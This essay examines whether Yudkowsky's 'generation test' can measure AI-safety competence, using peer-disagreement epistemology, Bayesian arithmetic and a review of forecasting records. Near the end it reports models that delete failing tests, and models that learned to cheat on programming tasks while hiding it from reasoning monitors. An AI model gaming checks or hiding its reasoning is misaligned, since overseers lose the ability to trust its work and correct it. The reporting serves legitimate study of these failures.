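A commenter under *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* hoped that Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagree about AI, would both grade the entries. No grades appeared in the thread. The forum's votes were the only marks that every entry could get, and they came without reasons. One reader asked people who had voted "disagree" in the discussion of Kulveit's entry to explain why.

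Voters could also see who had written what. In a small field where people know one another's reputations, a suggestion that would look confused coming from a beginner may look deep coming from a well-known researcher. One entrant apologised for being "a total amateur" before offering a long list of safeguards, many with a warning about how they might fail. A reader who saw only the list might have taken it more seriously.

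Yudkowsky had begun his answer before the entries came in, so he couldn't have designed all of it to beat them. But he kept the draft private and allowed up to two hours for polishing, and without a sealed copy, outsiders couldn't check what he changed. He also hadn't said how much each principle counted, or what would make a list with different principles "better" than his. As with Hubinger's five difficulties, only the person who set the question knew what he was looking for.

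Controlling what people had read would have been harder. Commenters posted some of Yudkowsky's earlier definitions for anyone attempting the task, and later linked to his finished answer, with a warning not to look too soon. Readers had only one entrant's own word for it that the entry combined original text with passages from an OpenAI language model. The entrant had spent an hour combining them and kept almost no record of which was which.

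### Two critics with the same objections

The most striking agreement was between two people who thought Yudkowsky was wrong. The commenter who had privately written down disagreements with his list was a graduate student in mathematics who was moving into alignment research. When Christiano published his own disagreements, the student compared the two sets and found eleven in common, including that researchers can study deception in weak systems first and that AI systems might turn out to be easier to understand from the inside than Yudkowsky expected. The student also named three objections that Christiano hadn't made.

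The student gave several reasons for keeping quiet. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work. The student also expected somebody better known to publish a better reply, and was afraid of looking like a newcomer who didn't understand the field. If Christiano had not written his post, an outsider counting published replies would not have known about the student's.

If reaching the same conclusions separately is a sign of competence in people who agree with Yudkowsky, it should also be one in these two. A defender could reply that criticising a list is probably easier than writing one, since its 43 points show the critic where to look. But Yudkowsky can't easily use this reply, because he treats criticising a list and writing one as the same ability.

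A better reply is that the two critics were not fully independent. They were answering the same document, and the student already knew the field well enough to be planning a course at Harvard on the kind of decision theory MIRI had developed. The student may also have absorbed some of Christiano's views from his earlier writing. Suppose that a capable reader has a 60% chance of noticing a real flaw in the list and a 10% chance of imagining one that isn't there. If two readers independently report the same flaw, their reports are 36 times as likely if the flaw is real, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. If the second reader is only repeating the first, the figure is 6. For Christiano and the student, it is probably somewhere between the two. The evidence is also weaker because the student did the matching, with both lists to hand.

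But anyone who discounts the student's objections for this reason also has to discount the worries of a young pessimist who grew up on Yudkowsky's essays and now sees the dangers he described.

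## Can agreement with the judge be evidence of competence?

A mathematics teacher hiring a tutor might give applicants problems she has already solved and judge them by whether they get her answers. This wouldn't be circular, because anyone can check her answers. Yudkowsky's test has the same form, but other researchers dispute his answers, and nobody can look up the correct ones. He may still learn something about researchers' competence from whether they agree with him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much.

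### What a matching list is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the people in a field are competent. If the list of dangers is right, a competent person has a 0.6 chance of writing it unprompted. If the list is wrong, that chance is 0.1, because competent people mostly reach other conclusions. Everyone else has a 0.05 chance of writing it either way, perhaps because they are drawn to pessimistic ideas.

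A judge who is 90% sure that the list is right reads a matching list by a stranger, whom he gives a 20% chance of being competent. He thinks a competent person would write a matching list with probability 0.6 if the list is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so he expects one with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55. Among 1,000 people, he would expect matching lists from 110 of the 200 competent people and 40 of the other 800. The chance that the stranger is competent rises to 110 in 150, or about 73%. A judge who is only 30% sure of the list expects a competent person to write it with probability 0.25. He would expect matching lists from 50 competent people and 40 others, so the stranger's chance rises from 20% to about 56%.

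Agreement can therefore be evidence of competence, but its strength depends on how much the judge already believes the list. Writing the list can even count against the stranger. Suppose competent people were careful enough to write a wrong list only 1% of the time. A judge who was certain that the list was wrong would then lower his estimate of the probability that the stranger is competent from 20% to about 5%. Two judges who disagree about the list can therefore both reason correctly and still reach opposite opinions of the stranger who wrote it.

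The stranger's answer also supports the list. Someone picked at random would write the list with probability 0.16 if it is right and 0.06 if it is wrong, so the first judge's confidence in it should rise from 90% to 96%. He should make that adjustment only once. If he then reasons that the stranger is competent, that competent people believe the list, and that the list is therefore even more likely to be right, he is counting the same answer again. Counting it twice would raise his confidence to 98%, and three times to 99%, although he would have learned nothing new.

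### Ann and Beth

These calculations let the judge use his opinion of the list to assess other people. Philosophers disagree about whether he may do that when the list itself is in dispute.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga considers how far people should change their minds when an adviser reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that they should set aside their reasoning about the disputed matter and ask how likely they would have thought beforehand that they would be right if the two disagreed. That probability should be their new confidence, adjusted for circumstances such as a heatwave in which the adviser can't think straight. Someone who had considered the adviser an equal should end up at 50%. Elga calls this rule the equal weight view.

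Elga argues for it with an example of two friends who watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them decides, whenever they disagree about the winner, that she is 70% likely to be right. After enough races she will be almost certain that she has the better record, although nobody has checked any of her judgments. Elga thinks this is absurd. Yudkowsky could reason the same way about the 27 disagreements that Paul Christiano published. If Yudkowsky were 70% sure of being right about each, and the 27 were independent, he could be about 99% sure of being right about most of them before anybody had run an experiment.

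The equal weight view seems to leave people with no opinions about anything controversial, since they all have clever friends who disagree with them. Elga answers this objection with the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, these other disagreements lead her to expect that Beth will get abortion wrong. So she doesn't consider Beth an equal on this subject and need not give Beth's opinion equal weight. If she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, Beth's disagreement should even make her more confident.

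This seems to permit what critics accuse Yudkowsky of doing. He thinks many researchers are wrong about how suddenly AI will improve and how much they can learn from weak systems, so he can expect them to be wrong about whether a particular plan will work.

Elga considers the objection that this is an "ostrich-like policy" of listening only to people who already agree. He answers that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his rule covers only how far the bare fact of disagreement should move them. Another objection is that Ann should treat abortion and all the related questions as one large question, on which she and Beth disagree. Elga replies that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was. She might respect Beth's judgment in mathematics or film criticism, but she has also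 set aside her view of whether those skills help with ethics, so the equal weight view gives no verdict.

That lets Ann keep her opinion, but it doesn't justify the generation test. Ann has found no evidence that Beth reasons badly, and Beth may dismiss Ann on the same grounds. A pessimist can likewise decline to defer to an optimist, but he can't tell a funder that his refusal measures the optimist's ability.

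Elga adds that when two people share most of their outlook, each may have to treat the other as an equal, or nearly one, on the questions that still divide them. Christiano accepts much of the list, so he comes much closer to sharing most of Yudkowsky's outlook than Barnett and colleagues do. If Elga is right, Yudkowsky should worry more about Christiano's objections than about those of people who reject his whole approach.

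### Setting the dispute aside

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a stricter rule, which he calls Independence. I must assess how much a critic's opinion is worth in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". The rule is meant to stop me from arguing that my belief is true, so a critic who disagrees is wrong and can be ignored. I could dismiss any number of experts that way.

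Christensen's standard case is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first should become much less confident, and he can't restore his confidence by pointing out that his friend got the wrong answer. But suppose he had worked carefully on paper, checked the result several times with a calculator, and then heard his friend announce $45 after apparently doing the same. Christensen thinks the first friend could reasonably suspect that something odd was going on, because two careful people hardly ever get different answers to such an easy sum. One of them is probably joking, drunk or unwell, and he can rule these out more easily for himself than for his friend. This argument satisfies the rule because it depends on how he got his answer, not on what the answer was, so he could have made it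 before seeing the bill.

Applied to the generation test, Independence would forbid an examiner who disagrees with researchers about whether point 30 is true to mark them down for rejecting it. He could still ask whether they have read the arguments, whether they have found mistakes that other people later admitted, and whether they can explain a view they reject. Christensen similarly doubts that Ann would have no opinion of Beth's reliability once she had set their disputes aside, because Ann knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments.

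Christensen argues that the rule does not give cranks too much power, because people must revise their beliefs only insofar as they have good independent reason to think the critic is as well informed as they are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. He imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis has told him so. The man disputes so much that there is hardly any neutral ground on which to assess him, so nobody has such a reason to trust him. As a disagreement spreads to more subjects, independent reasons become weaker and the pressure to compromise gradually fades. Yudkowsky and Christiano still have a good deal of neutral ground, since they have argued with each other for years and each can see how the other handles a technical question.

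Repeated disagreement can also be evidence that somebody is unreliable, as Christensen shows with almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and the other 1% come from a hopeless publisher and are only 1% accurate. A woman knows that hers came from a good publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, her confidence in that entry should fall from 98% to about 60%, assuming that each claim is either true or false and that the almanacs' errors are independent. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts hers on 17 unrelated facts in a row, it almost certainly came from the hopeless publisher, and she can go back to trusting her own.

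Yudkowsky's situation differs from the woman's in two ways that make it harder for him to treat his critics as hopeless almanacs. She trusts her almanac because of who published it, a reason she would have even if she had never opened it. He would need a reason, independent of the list, to trust his own judgment. Her 17 facts are also unrelated, whereas several of Christiano's 27 disagreements stem from his expectation that AI will improve gradually. If that expectation is wrong, those disagreements come from a single mistake, which is poor evidence that he is unreliable in general. He also agrees with Yudkowsky on 19 points, and a hopeless almanac would hardly ever agree with a good one.

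Other philosophers have found problems with the wording of Independence. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to it and defends a revised version.

### Why the arguments still count

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks that rules of this kind can leave out the most important evidence. He imagines two people who study the same facts. One decides that a hypothesis is 80% likely and the other that it is 20% likely, and the facts support 20%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%, regardless of who read the facts correctly. Kelly thinks each should weigh the original evidence as well as the other's opinion. He calls this the total evidence view.

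Opinions are still some evidence on this view. Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a conjecture alone and then shows the proof to several colleagues, who each independently judge it unsound. She should lose some confidence even if the proof is correct, because she knows that she can make mistakes without noticing. But a correct proof is very strong evidence, and it doesn't become worthless because one colleague fails to follow it.

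Kelly also replies to the horse-race example. He agrees that it would be absurd to give oneself a 70% chance of being right in every disagreement, whatever the evidence, but he thinks the right figure depends on the arguments in each case. He describes a seminar in which a fellow student seems sensible at the first meeting, but over the term relies on flimsy arguments and gives weak replies to objections. Kelly thinks it may be reasonable to conclude that the student is not an equal after all, although the only evidence comes from the disputed questions themselves. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the replies really were weak or the listener was too dogmatic to see their merits, and Kelly admits that these can feel the same to the listener.

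This is the best philosophical support for Yudkowsky's practice. If he asks people about an obvious flaw in their plan and they have no good answer, he has learned something about them, and it would be strange for him to disregard it because they disagree with him about AI. But the evidence against the student in Kelly's seminar is how he argued when people pressed him, and an examiner who compares two lists doesn't see how the researcher argues. A researcher who leaves out point 10 may have a strong argument against it that nobody has asked to hear.

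The total evidence view also helps a funder less than it helps Yudkowsky. If he has judged the arguments correctly, the view lets him think less of people who have judged them badly. A funder who can't follow the arguments sees only two people, each convinced that the other's replies are weak. Christensen's rule suits the funder better because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on who is right about AI. Even if Kelly is right about what Yudkowsky may privately believe, Yudkowsky needs such evidence to certify researchers to anyone who doubts the list.

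Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. *More Hope for Conciliationism* connects it to whether evidence that a person may have reasoned badly should change their opinion of the original subject at all, and treats that question as open.

### A fuel gauge that checks itself

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) explains the difficulty in judging a judge. In logical circularity, the conclusion appears among the premises. Epistemic circularity is less obvious. Suppose somebody tries to prove that eyesight is reliable by collecting many beliefs that people formed by looking, and finds that 97% of them were true. No premise states that eyesight is reliable, but somebody had to rely on eyesight to check whether the beliefs were true.

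Alston doesn't conclude that such an argument is worthless. If people can have good grounds for believing what they see without first proving that their eyes work, they can have good grounds for the premises and reason from them to the conclusion. But the argument can't rationally persuade anybody who really doubts eyesight, since they will doubt the premises too. In a later and more damaging remark, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston says that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can use it to show that it has a good record. Such arguments don't help people who want to know whether to trust crystal balls or eyesight.

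The encyclopedia also retells Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. When it reads "full", she believes it, and notes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She does this on many days with many readings, finds that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes that it is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. The gauge is in fact reliable, so every belief Roxanne formed along the way was true, but she would have recorded the same perfect score with a broken gauge. Stewart Cohen calls the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge, because it seems that nobody should be able to learn so much so easily.

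If an examiner marks researchers by his own view of the dangers and takes the results as evidence that his view is sound, he is in Roxanne's position. He will give high marks to researchers who share his view and low marks to those who don't, whether or not he is right. The generation test isn't logically circular, since "Yudkowsky is competent" needn't be among its premises, and it might pick out the right people. But if Yudkowsky does the marking, the marks give people who don't already trust him no reason to do so.

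Critics can take this objection too far. If we had to show that a source of belief was reliable before relying on it, we would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on, and we would never know anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers have struggled to avoid this total scepticism without making knowledge too easy to get. So asking who certified Yudkowsky isn't enough, because we could ask the same about any judge.

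A better reply draws on Alston's idea of a basic source, which is one that every good argument for its reliability has to rely on. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic, and people accept circularity there because they have no choice. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because Roxanne could check it by emptying the tank and pouring in a measured amount of petrol. One person's judgment about AI isn't basic either, because other people can compare it with proofs, experiments and events. So Yudkowsky can't ask people to trust his judgment the way they have to trust their own eyes.

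### How people judge their sources

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues tested how people respond to simple claims from various sources. Without being prompted, participants revised their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was. They also gave more weight to claims from sources they thought were more reliable. Each habit is sensible, but together they let people use a belief to discount the evidence against it.

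Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow used computer simulations to study the consequences in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018). Their simulated agents were ideal reasoners except that they didn't know how good their evidence was. The researchers compared ways of estimating its quality, including adjusting trust after learning how things turned out and adjusting it by how well the evidence fitted an agent's expectations. They found that misjudging the quality of evidence could lead agents to inaccurate beliefs, though under some conditions agents who misjudged it still reached accurate ones. There were also conditions in which no strategy helped.

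A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Two judges read the same ten reports on whether the list is right, which alternate between for and against, starting with one in favour. Each report comes from a new source, which is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right half the time). The reports balance, so both judges should end as confident as they began, one 90% sure of the list and the other 30% sure.

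But suppose each judge first decides how far to trust a source by whether it agrees with him, then weighs its report by that level of trust. The first judge will end up about 98% sure of the list and the second about 15% sure. Each has used his opinion twice, once to grade the source and once as the starting point for weighing its report. Both will think the good sources mostly agreed with them.

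This danger applies to optimists as well as to Yudkowsky. A researcher who expects alignment to be manageable, and who trusts colleagues less whenever they sound alarmed, will become increasingly confident in the same way.

### Twenty silent researchers

A judge who counts agreement as evidence of competence must also count failure to agree as evidence about the list. Suppose twenty people, working independently, try to say what could go wrong with AI, and none produces the list. On the earlier figures, with 20% of people competent, each had a 16% chance of writing it if it is right and a 6% chance if it is wrong. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.84²⁰ (about 3%) if the list is right and 0.94²⁰ (about 29%) if it is wrong. A judge who began 90% sure that the list is right should end about 49% sure.

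The judge should also think a little less of the twenty. If only one person had failed, that person's chance of being competent would have fallen from 20% to about 11%. When all twenty fail, each person's chance falls only to about 14%, because the additional failures give the judge less reason to think that a competent person would have written the list.

But if only 1% of people are competent, twenty failures are almost equally likely whether the list is right (about 32%) or wrong (about 35%), and the judge's confidence falls only from 90% to 89%. This reasoning is sound if he had good grounds for the 1% before he heard from the twenty.

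The argument becomes circular when he infers the 1% from the researchers' silence. He starts out thinking that a fifth of the field is competent, sees that nobody has written the list, and decides that competent people must be much rarer. He then argues that, because competent people are so rare, the silence is no evidence about the list. He therefore counts the silence against the researchers but not against the list, which is a more exact form of the complaint that evidence counts in only one direction.

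A judge who doesn't know how rare competence is can reason properly by revising his estimate of its rarity and his confidence in the list together. Suppose he begins 90% sure that the list is right and thinks it equally likely that 20% or 1% of people are competent. After twenty failures, he should be about 85% sure that the lower figure is correct, and his confidence in the list should fall to about 83%. He can therefore properly conclude from the silence that competence is rare, but he must also become less confident in the list. His confidence should fall further if he had firmly expected competence to be common. If he had begun 90% sure of the 20% figure, his confidence in the list should fall to about 64%.

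A judge who believes that competence is rare should also be less confident that someone who passes is competent. If 1% of people are competent and everybody else still has a 5% chance of writing the list, even a judge who is 90% sure of the list should give somebody who writes it only a 10% chance of being competent. That would apply to Yudkowsky too. A pessimist can avoid this by supposing that incompetent people almost never write such a list. If their chance of writing it is only 0.1%, the chance that its author is competent goes back up to about 85%. But that assumption about incompetent people needs its own evidence.

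### What a consistent pessimist can say

A pessimist can honestly explain in several ways why so few people wrote the list, but each explanation strengthens one part of his case and weakens another.

The simplest explanation for the silence is that few people tried. Suppose each of the twenty had a 20% chance of being competent and only a one-in-five chance of having tried. The judge's confidence in the list should then fall only to about 86%. But the silence is also weak evidence against the twenty, whose chance of being competent falls only to about 18%. If few people tried, Yudkowsky can keep his confidence in the list, but he must give up his main evidence that nobody else could have written it.

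He might also say that the twenty were not really independent. Kelly holds that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and cites an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly everyone of Cohen's generation who studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a technical distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident, and thought students had been especially impressed by their own teachers' reasons. If the twenty researchers belonged to four groups of five, and the members of each group all thought alike, their silence would count as only four independent failures, and the judge should stay about 85% sure.

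Or he could argue that competence is rare, using outside evidence such as how few programmers find serious flaws in their own security systems. Twenty failures would then be only weak evidence against the list, but a large enough number would still count against it. If 1% of people are competent, two hundred failures would lower the judge's confidence in the list from 90% to about 76%.

Yudkowsky would do better to admit that other people had written much of the list, because insisting that he is alone weakens the case for it. If three of the twenty had produced it independently, the judge's confidence should rise from 90% to about 96%, because three successes are close to what he would expect if the list is right and more than he would expect if it is wrong. Evan Hubinger's map of earlier work and Wei Dai's list of dangers therefore support Yudkowsky's forecast more than his claim to be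 the only person who could write such a document does. They match his list only in part, and Hubinger and Dai were not fully independent of him, so the real gain in confidence would be smaller.

Finally, he may think the arguments for the list are so good that no amount of silence from other people should matter much. A judge who began 99% sure would still be about 91% sure after twenty failures. Kelly would allow this if the arguments are that strong. To convince anybody else, the pessimist would have to set out those arguments, and a reader could then weigh them without knowing who could write the list.

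## Do predictions that have come due provide an outside check?

Forecasts about AI that have come due offer an outside check, because people who disagree about alignment can usually agree on whether something has happened. For example, a funder who can't follow the technical arguments can still find out whether an AI has won a gold medal in mathematics.

A forecast helps an outsider choose between two people only if they expected different things. If one gave an event an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%, its occurrence favours the first by four to one. If both gave it 90%, it favours neither. This seriously limits the check here, because many of Yudkowsky's critics accept much of his list. When a danger that he and Paul Christiano both described appears in a real system, readers have reason to take the danger more seriously and to think better of both men, but no new reason to think that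 only Yudkowsky could have described it.

### Marking the list after four years

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* is an attempt to compare the list with events point by point. The reviewer, who is not an alignment researcher, reread the list and the replies to it in April 2026, asked better-informed people for comments, and looked through alignment research done since the list was published. Where a point seemed to imply something about existing models, the reviewer compared it with how those models behave. The reviewer ticked the points they accepted and had little to add to.

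The reviewer gave most of the technical points a favorable verdict. The reviewer even sided with Yudkowsky against Christiano on point 13, about problems that don't appear in weak systems, because Yudkowsky had already acknowledged Christiano's objection in the point itself. Other verdicts were less favorable, and commenters disputed several of them.

| Yudkowsky's claim | The reviewer's verdict | A commenter's reply |
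|---|---|---|
| Point 4: the world can't just decide not to build AGI | Probably wrong, since governments could enforce a pause of more than two years | The full point allows for this: restraint only buys time unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere |
| Point 15: fast gains may break many safeguards at once | No such jump had happened by April 2026 | People were still the bottleneck in AI research, so none was due yet |
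| Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals | Doubtful, since AI agents accept new instructions halfway through a task | Present systems may not be coherent enough for the conflict to show |
| Point 30: people can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world | Wrong, since the reviewer could follow everything AI models did in security research | People might need months or years to understand a design for nanotechnology |

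In most rows, the two sides agree about what has happened but disagree about whether Yudkowsky's claim applies to it yet. The reviewer came to think this was the list's main weakness. Its arguments depend on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", and Yudkowsky doesn't say how powerful or how far. Nearly everyone agrees that a method might fail on a powerful enough system. They disagree about whether it will fail before AI has helped find a better one, and the reviewer found no answer to this in the list.

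The longest argument was about point 8, which says that the best methods for solving problems people want an AI to solve will readily carry over to problems they don't, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky's claim had turned out wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular kinds of work, and a model improves much faster at the work it trains on than at anything else. Companies could therefore train models to review transcripts or catch cheating without making them equally good at taking over the world.

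Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. Software engineering is one of the skills he would rather AI lacked, because it speeds up AI research. Models had become far better at it than at the conceptual work that alignment needs. He argued that companies can push one skill only a little ahead of the rest, and that training a model to be a better engineer also makes it a better lawyer. The reviewer asked why, in that case, companies didn't train on mathematics alone, which is cheaper. Habryka answered that a model trained only on mathematics would soon stop improving even at mathematics.

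This dispute could be settled without judging anyone's competence. The reviewer suggested finding out how much of the gain from training on software appears in software tasks and how much in other tasks, and assumed that the companies had already measured this. Both sides would still have to agree on how much carry-over counts as "readily". If Yudkowsky had specified an amount in 2022, an outsider could judge whether point 8 was correct.

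The reviewer also withdrew a criticism of Yudkowsky's point 19, which says that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world and not just about its own inputs. The reviewer had compared this to the complaint that language models "just" predict the next word, but agreed to remove the passage after a commenter explained what Yudkowsky meant. Another commenter then challenged point 19 with better evidence. Older models would sometimes delete a broken program's tests so that nothing could fail. Newer models do this less often, so developers have some influence over whether a model pursues the appearance of passing tests or a working program. The first commenter replied that nobody knows what the newer models want or how to choose it reliably.

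The reviewer skipped points 37 to 43, which are about people in the field, and so did not assess the generation test. The review still matters to the test because it checks how reliable the examiner is.

### Was Christiano closer?

The reviewer concluded that, after four years of progress, Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. In his 2022 reply to the list, Christiano had described developers training AI on many short tasks, with useful work arriving first in fields such as software engineering. By 2026 companies were training models in much this way, and mathematicians and scientists were getting results by working closely with the models. The reviewer thought Christiano had even anticipated the practice of measuring an AI by the length of the tasks it can finish.

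Yudkowsky often answers such comparisons by saying that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reviewer accepted that this could be true, but observed that some of the people arguing with Yudkowsky had predicted the path of AI development rather well, and had cited those predictions in the argument. A bystander then has to consider that they may know something about AI that Yudkowsky doesn't.

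The reviewer had at first written that Yudkowsky was "surrounded by" people with good predictions. A commenter called this misleading because it was "basically just Paul", whose lead wasn't huge. Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about mathematics. The commenter also reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which something doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. (Christiano usually means the output of the world economy.)

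Another commenter objected that Christiano wasn't alone, because the commenter and others had endorsed his predictions in advance. Around 2018 the commenter had dismissed an idea picked up from reading MIRI, that an AI would improve itself to overwhelming power within days or months, before anyone had built anything comparable. People now say that MIRI only refused to rule this out. The commenter couldn't tell whether that was true, but knew that deferring to MIRI would have led to bad predictions. A third person cited a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky explicitly left the speed of self-improvement open and argued for preparing for the fastest plausible case.

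The first commenter dropped the phrase "basically just Paul" but still thought nobody had predicted the path precisely, and the reviewer reworded the sentence. Everyone in the exchange put Christiano ahead, but they disagreed about by how much.

Christiano's successful predictions should count for something with a funder, though less than it might seem. Several of them follow from a single expectation, that AI would improve gradually through ordinary commercial training, so they are no more independent of each other than his disagreements with Yudkowsky are. The reviewer also chose which of his remarks to count after seeing how things turned out.

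Yudkowsky's way of forecasting makes his predictions harder to score. In the discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, Christiano said that he spreads his expectations over many possible futures and answers most questions with probabilities, which he contrasted with "bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'". Nate Soares warned that Christiano's approach could lead someone to think about one feature of the future at a time and end up hoping for a combination that can't exist, like a number that is both odd and even. Soares wanted optimists to describe at least one good future in full. That would test whether their hopes are consistent, but outsiders would still need probabilities to judge whose expectations were more accurate.

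### The Olympiad bet

The bet that Christiano lost does meet the condition of opposed predictions. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano recorded their forecasts early in 2022. He put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

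In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, although neither man had called this likely. If Christiano's probability was 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%, the result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view. A reader who had been evenly split over which of them understood AI progress better should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the standard term for a factor of two.

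If no AI had won gold, the result would have been only weak evidence in Christiano's favor, because the chance of that was 92% on his view and 84% on Yudkowsky's, a ratio of about 1.1 to one. An AI did win gold, which was much stronger evidence. Still, anyone who wanted to be 99% sure which man was the better forecaster would need about seven independent results as strong as this one, all pointing the same way.

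The result is also weak evidence about alignment. It suggests that AI may improve faster than Christiano expected, leaving people less time to prepare. But a researcher could have been badly wrong about the Olympiad and still right about whether people can train a powerful system to accept correction.

### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's earlier predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022, the same month as the list. He argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and hadn't obviously learned from it. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Soon afterwards, he thought his own team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. Garfinkel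 concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

One critic compared citing Yudkowsky's old forecast to digging up a dumb school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel didn't accept the school essay comparison, arguing that very few young people decide that a technology is about to kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it, and describe themselves as the only person alive who can. He thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

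Garfinkel had said from the start that his review's examples were cherry-picked, but he later said he should have explained how he picked them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the first cases that came to mind. He admitted that he had done little to weigh them against Yudkowsky's successes, and that the review's main conclusion was under-supported. This is a serious flaw in a check on someone's record, because a critic could find ten failures to write about even if a forecaster got thirty out of forty bold predictions right.

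An alignment researcher who disliked the review replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided large claims, often because they didn't have the early ideas. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought most readers should still move towards his general outlook because it is so hard to know which ideas to take seriously.

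Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and putting accurate probabilities on them are different abilities, and he didn't dispute that Yudkowsky had the first. The distinction matters for the generation test, which is supposed to measure something like originality. Yudkowsky could have a poor forecasting record and still be able to notice dangers, but the record would be a reason to doubt him as an examiner, because an examiner has to judge how likely each danger is to be fatal.

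Garfinkel also questioned whether being early is a sign of reliability. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject for longest, but they may be attached to it, and they may have been early because they were convinced before there was enough evidence. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. He gave the example of Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the danger from AI, came to accept it, and then analysed why he had been wrong. Yudkowsky says in point 39 that he has little hope for people who needed someone else's argument, but on Garfinkel's reasoning, some of them may be better judges than the person who persuaded them.

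### Hidden shortcuts

Yudkowsky argues in point 27 that if developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Google described a very similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, engineers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

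The penalty acted on what the model wrote, not on a reading of its internal workings, so this isn't quite the case Yudkowsky had in mind. It is still good evidence for point 27, but it does little to favor Yudkowsky over other researchers, because a great many people expected the same result.

Evan Hubinger had cited earlier writing for this point when he mapped the list onto the field's published work. In November 2021, seven months before the list, Yudkowsky told Rohin Shah, a much more optimistic alignment researcher at DeepMind, that a company might see a warning sign and be unable to fix the problem behind it. Shah asked whether he meant that people could "patch things such that things look fixed", and said this made sense. Yudkowsky then agreed that the easy remedies only make a problem invisible. OpenAI researchers produced this effect in a 2025 experiment. When they penalised a model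 for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about them. Google itself gave the training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result is strong evidence against the view that punishing bad reasoning would simply produce honest work, but it barely helps decide between Yudkowsky's views and those of Hubinger or Shah.

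### What can an AI learn from text?

The reasoning behind point 32 has held up less well. Yudkowsky says there that imitating human words probably can't produce a powerful system, because words show only the surface of thought. He had argued about this with Shah in the same series of conversations, after Shah described a scheme in which two copies of an AI trained entirely on text would debate a question while a person judged. Yudkowsky's first objection was that such an AI would never become capable enough to matter. He expected very large networks trained on online text to fail to learn "smart-human-level engineering reasoning before the world ends".

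Yudkowsky reasoned that people's ability to investigate and build things had grown out of practice, such as children playing with blocks and early humans spending a very long time chipping stone into axes, and had only later shown up in their writing. He thought a network trained only on the writing might have no gradual path to the ability itself. He imagined that a descendant of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play games, would end the world while people were still trying to get language models to design something new.

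Shah agreed that training on text alone would probably lose to other methods. But he said he would be especially surprised if nobody could find a fairly simple way to reach that ability within text, such as training an AI to imitate a person reasoning well.

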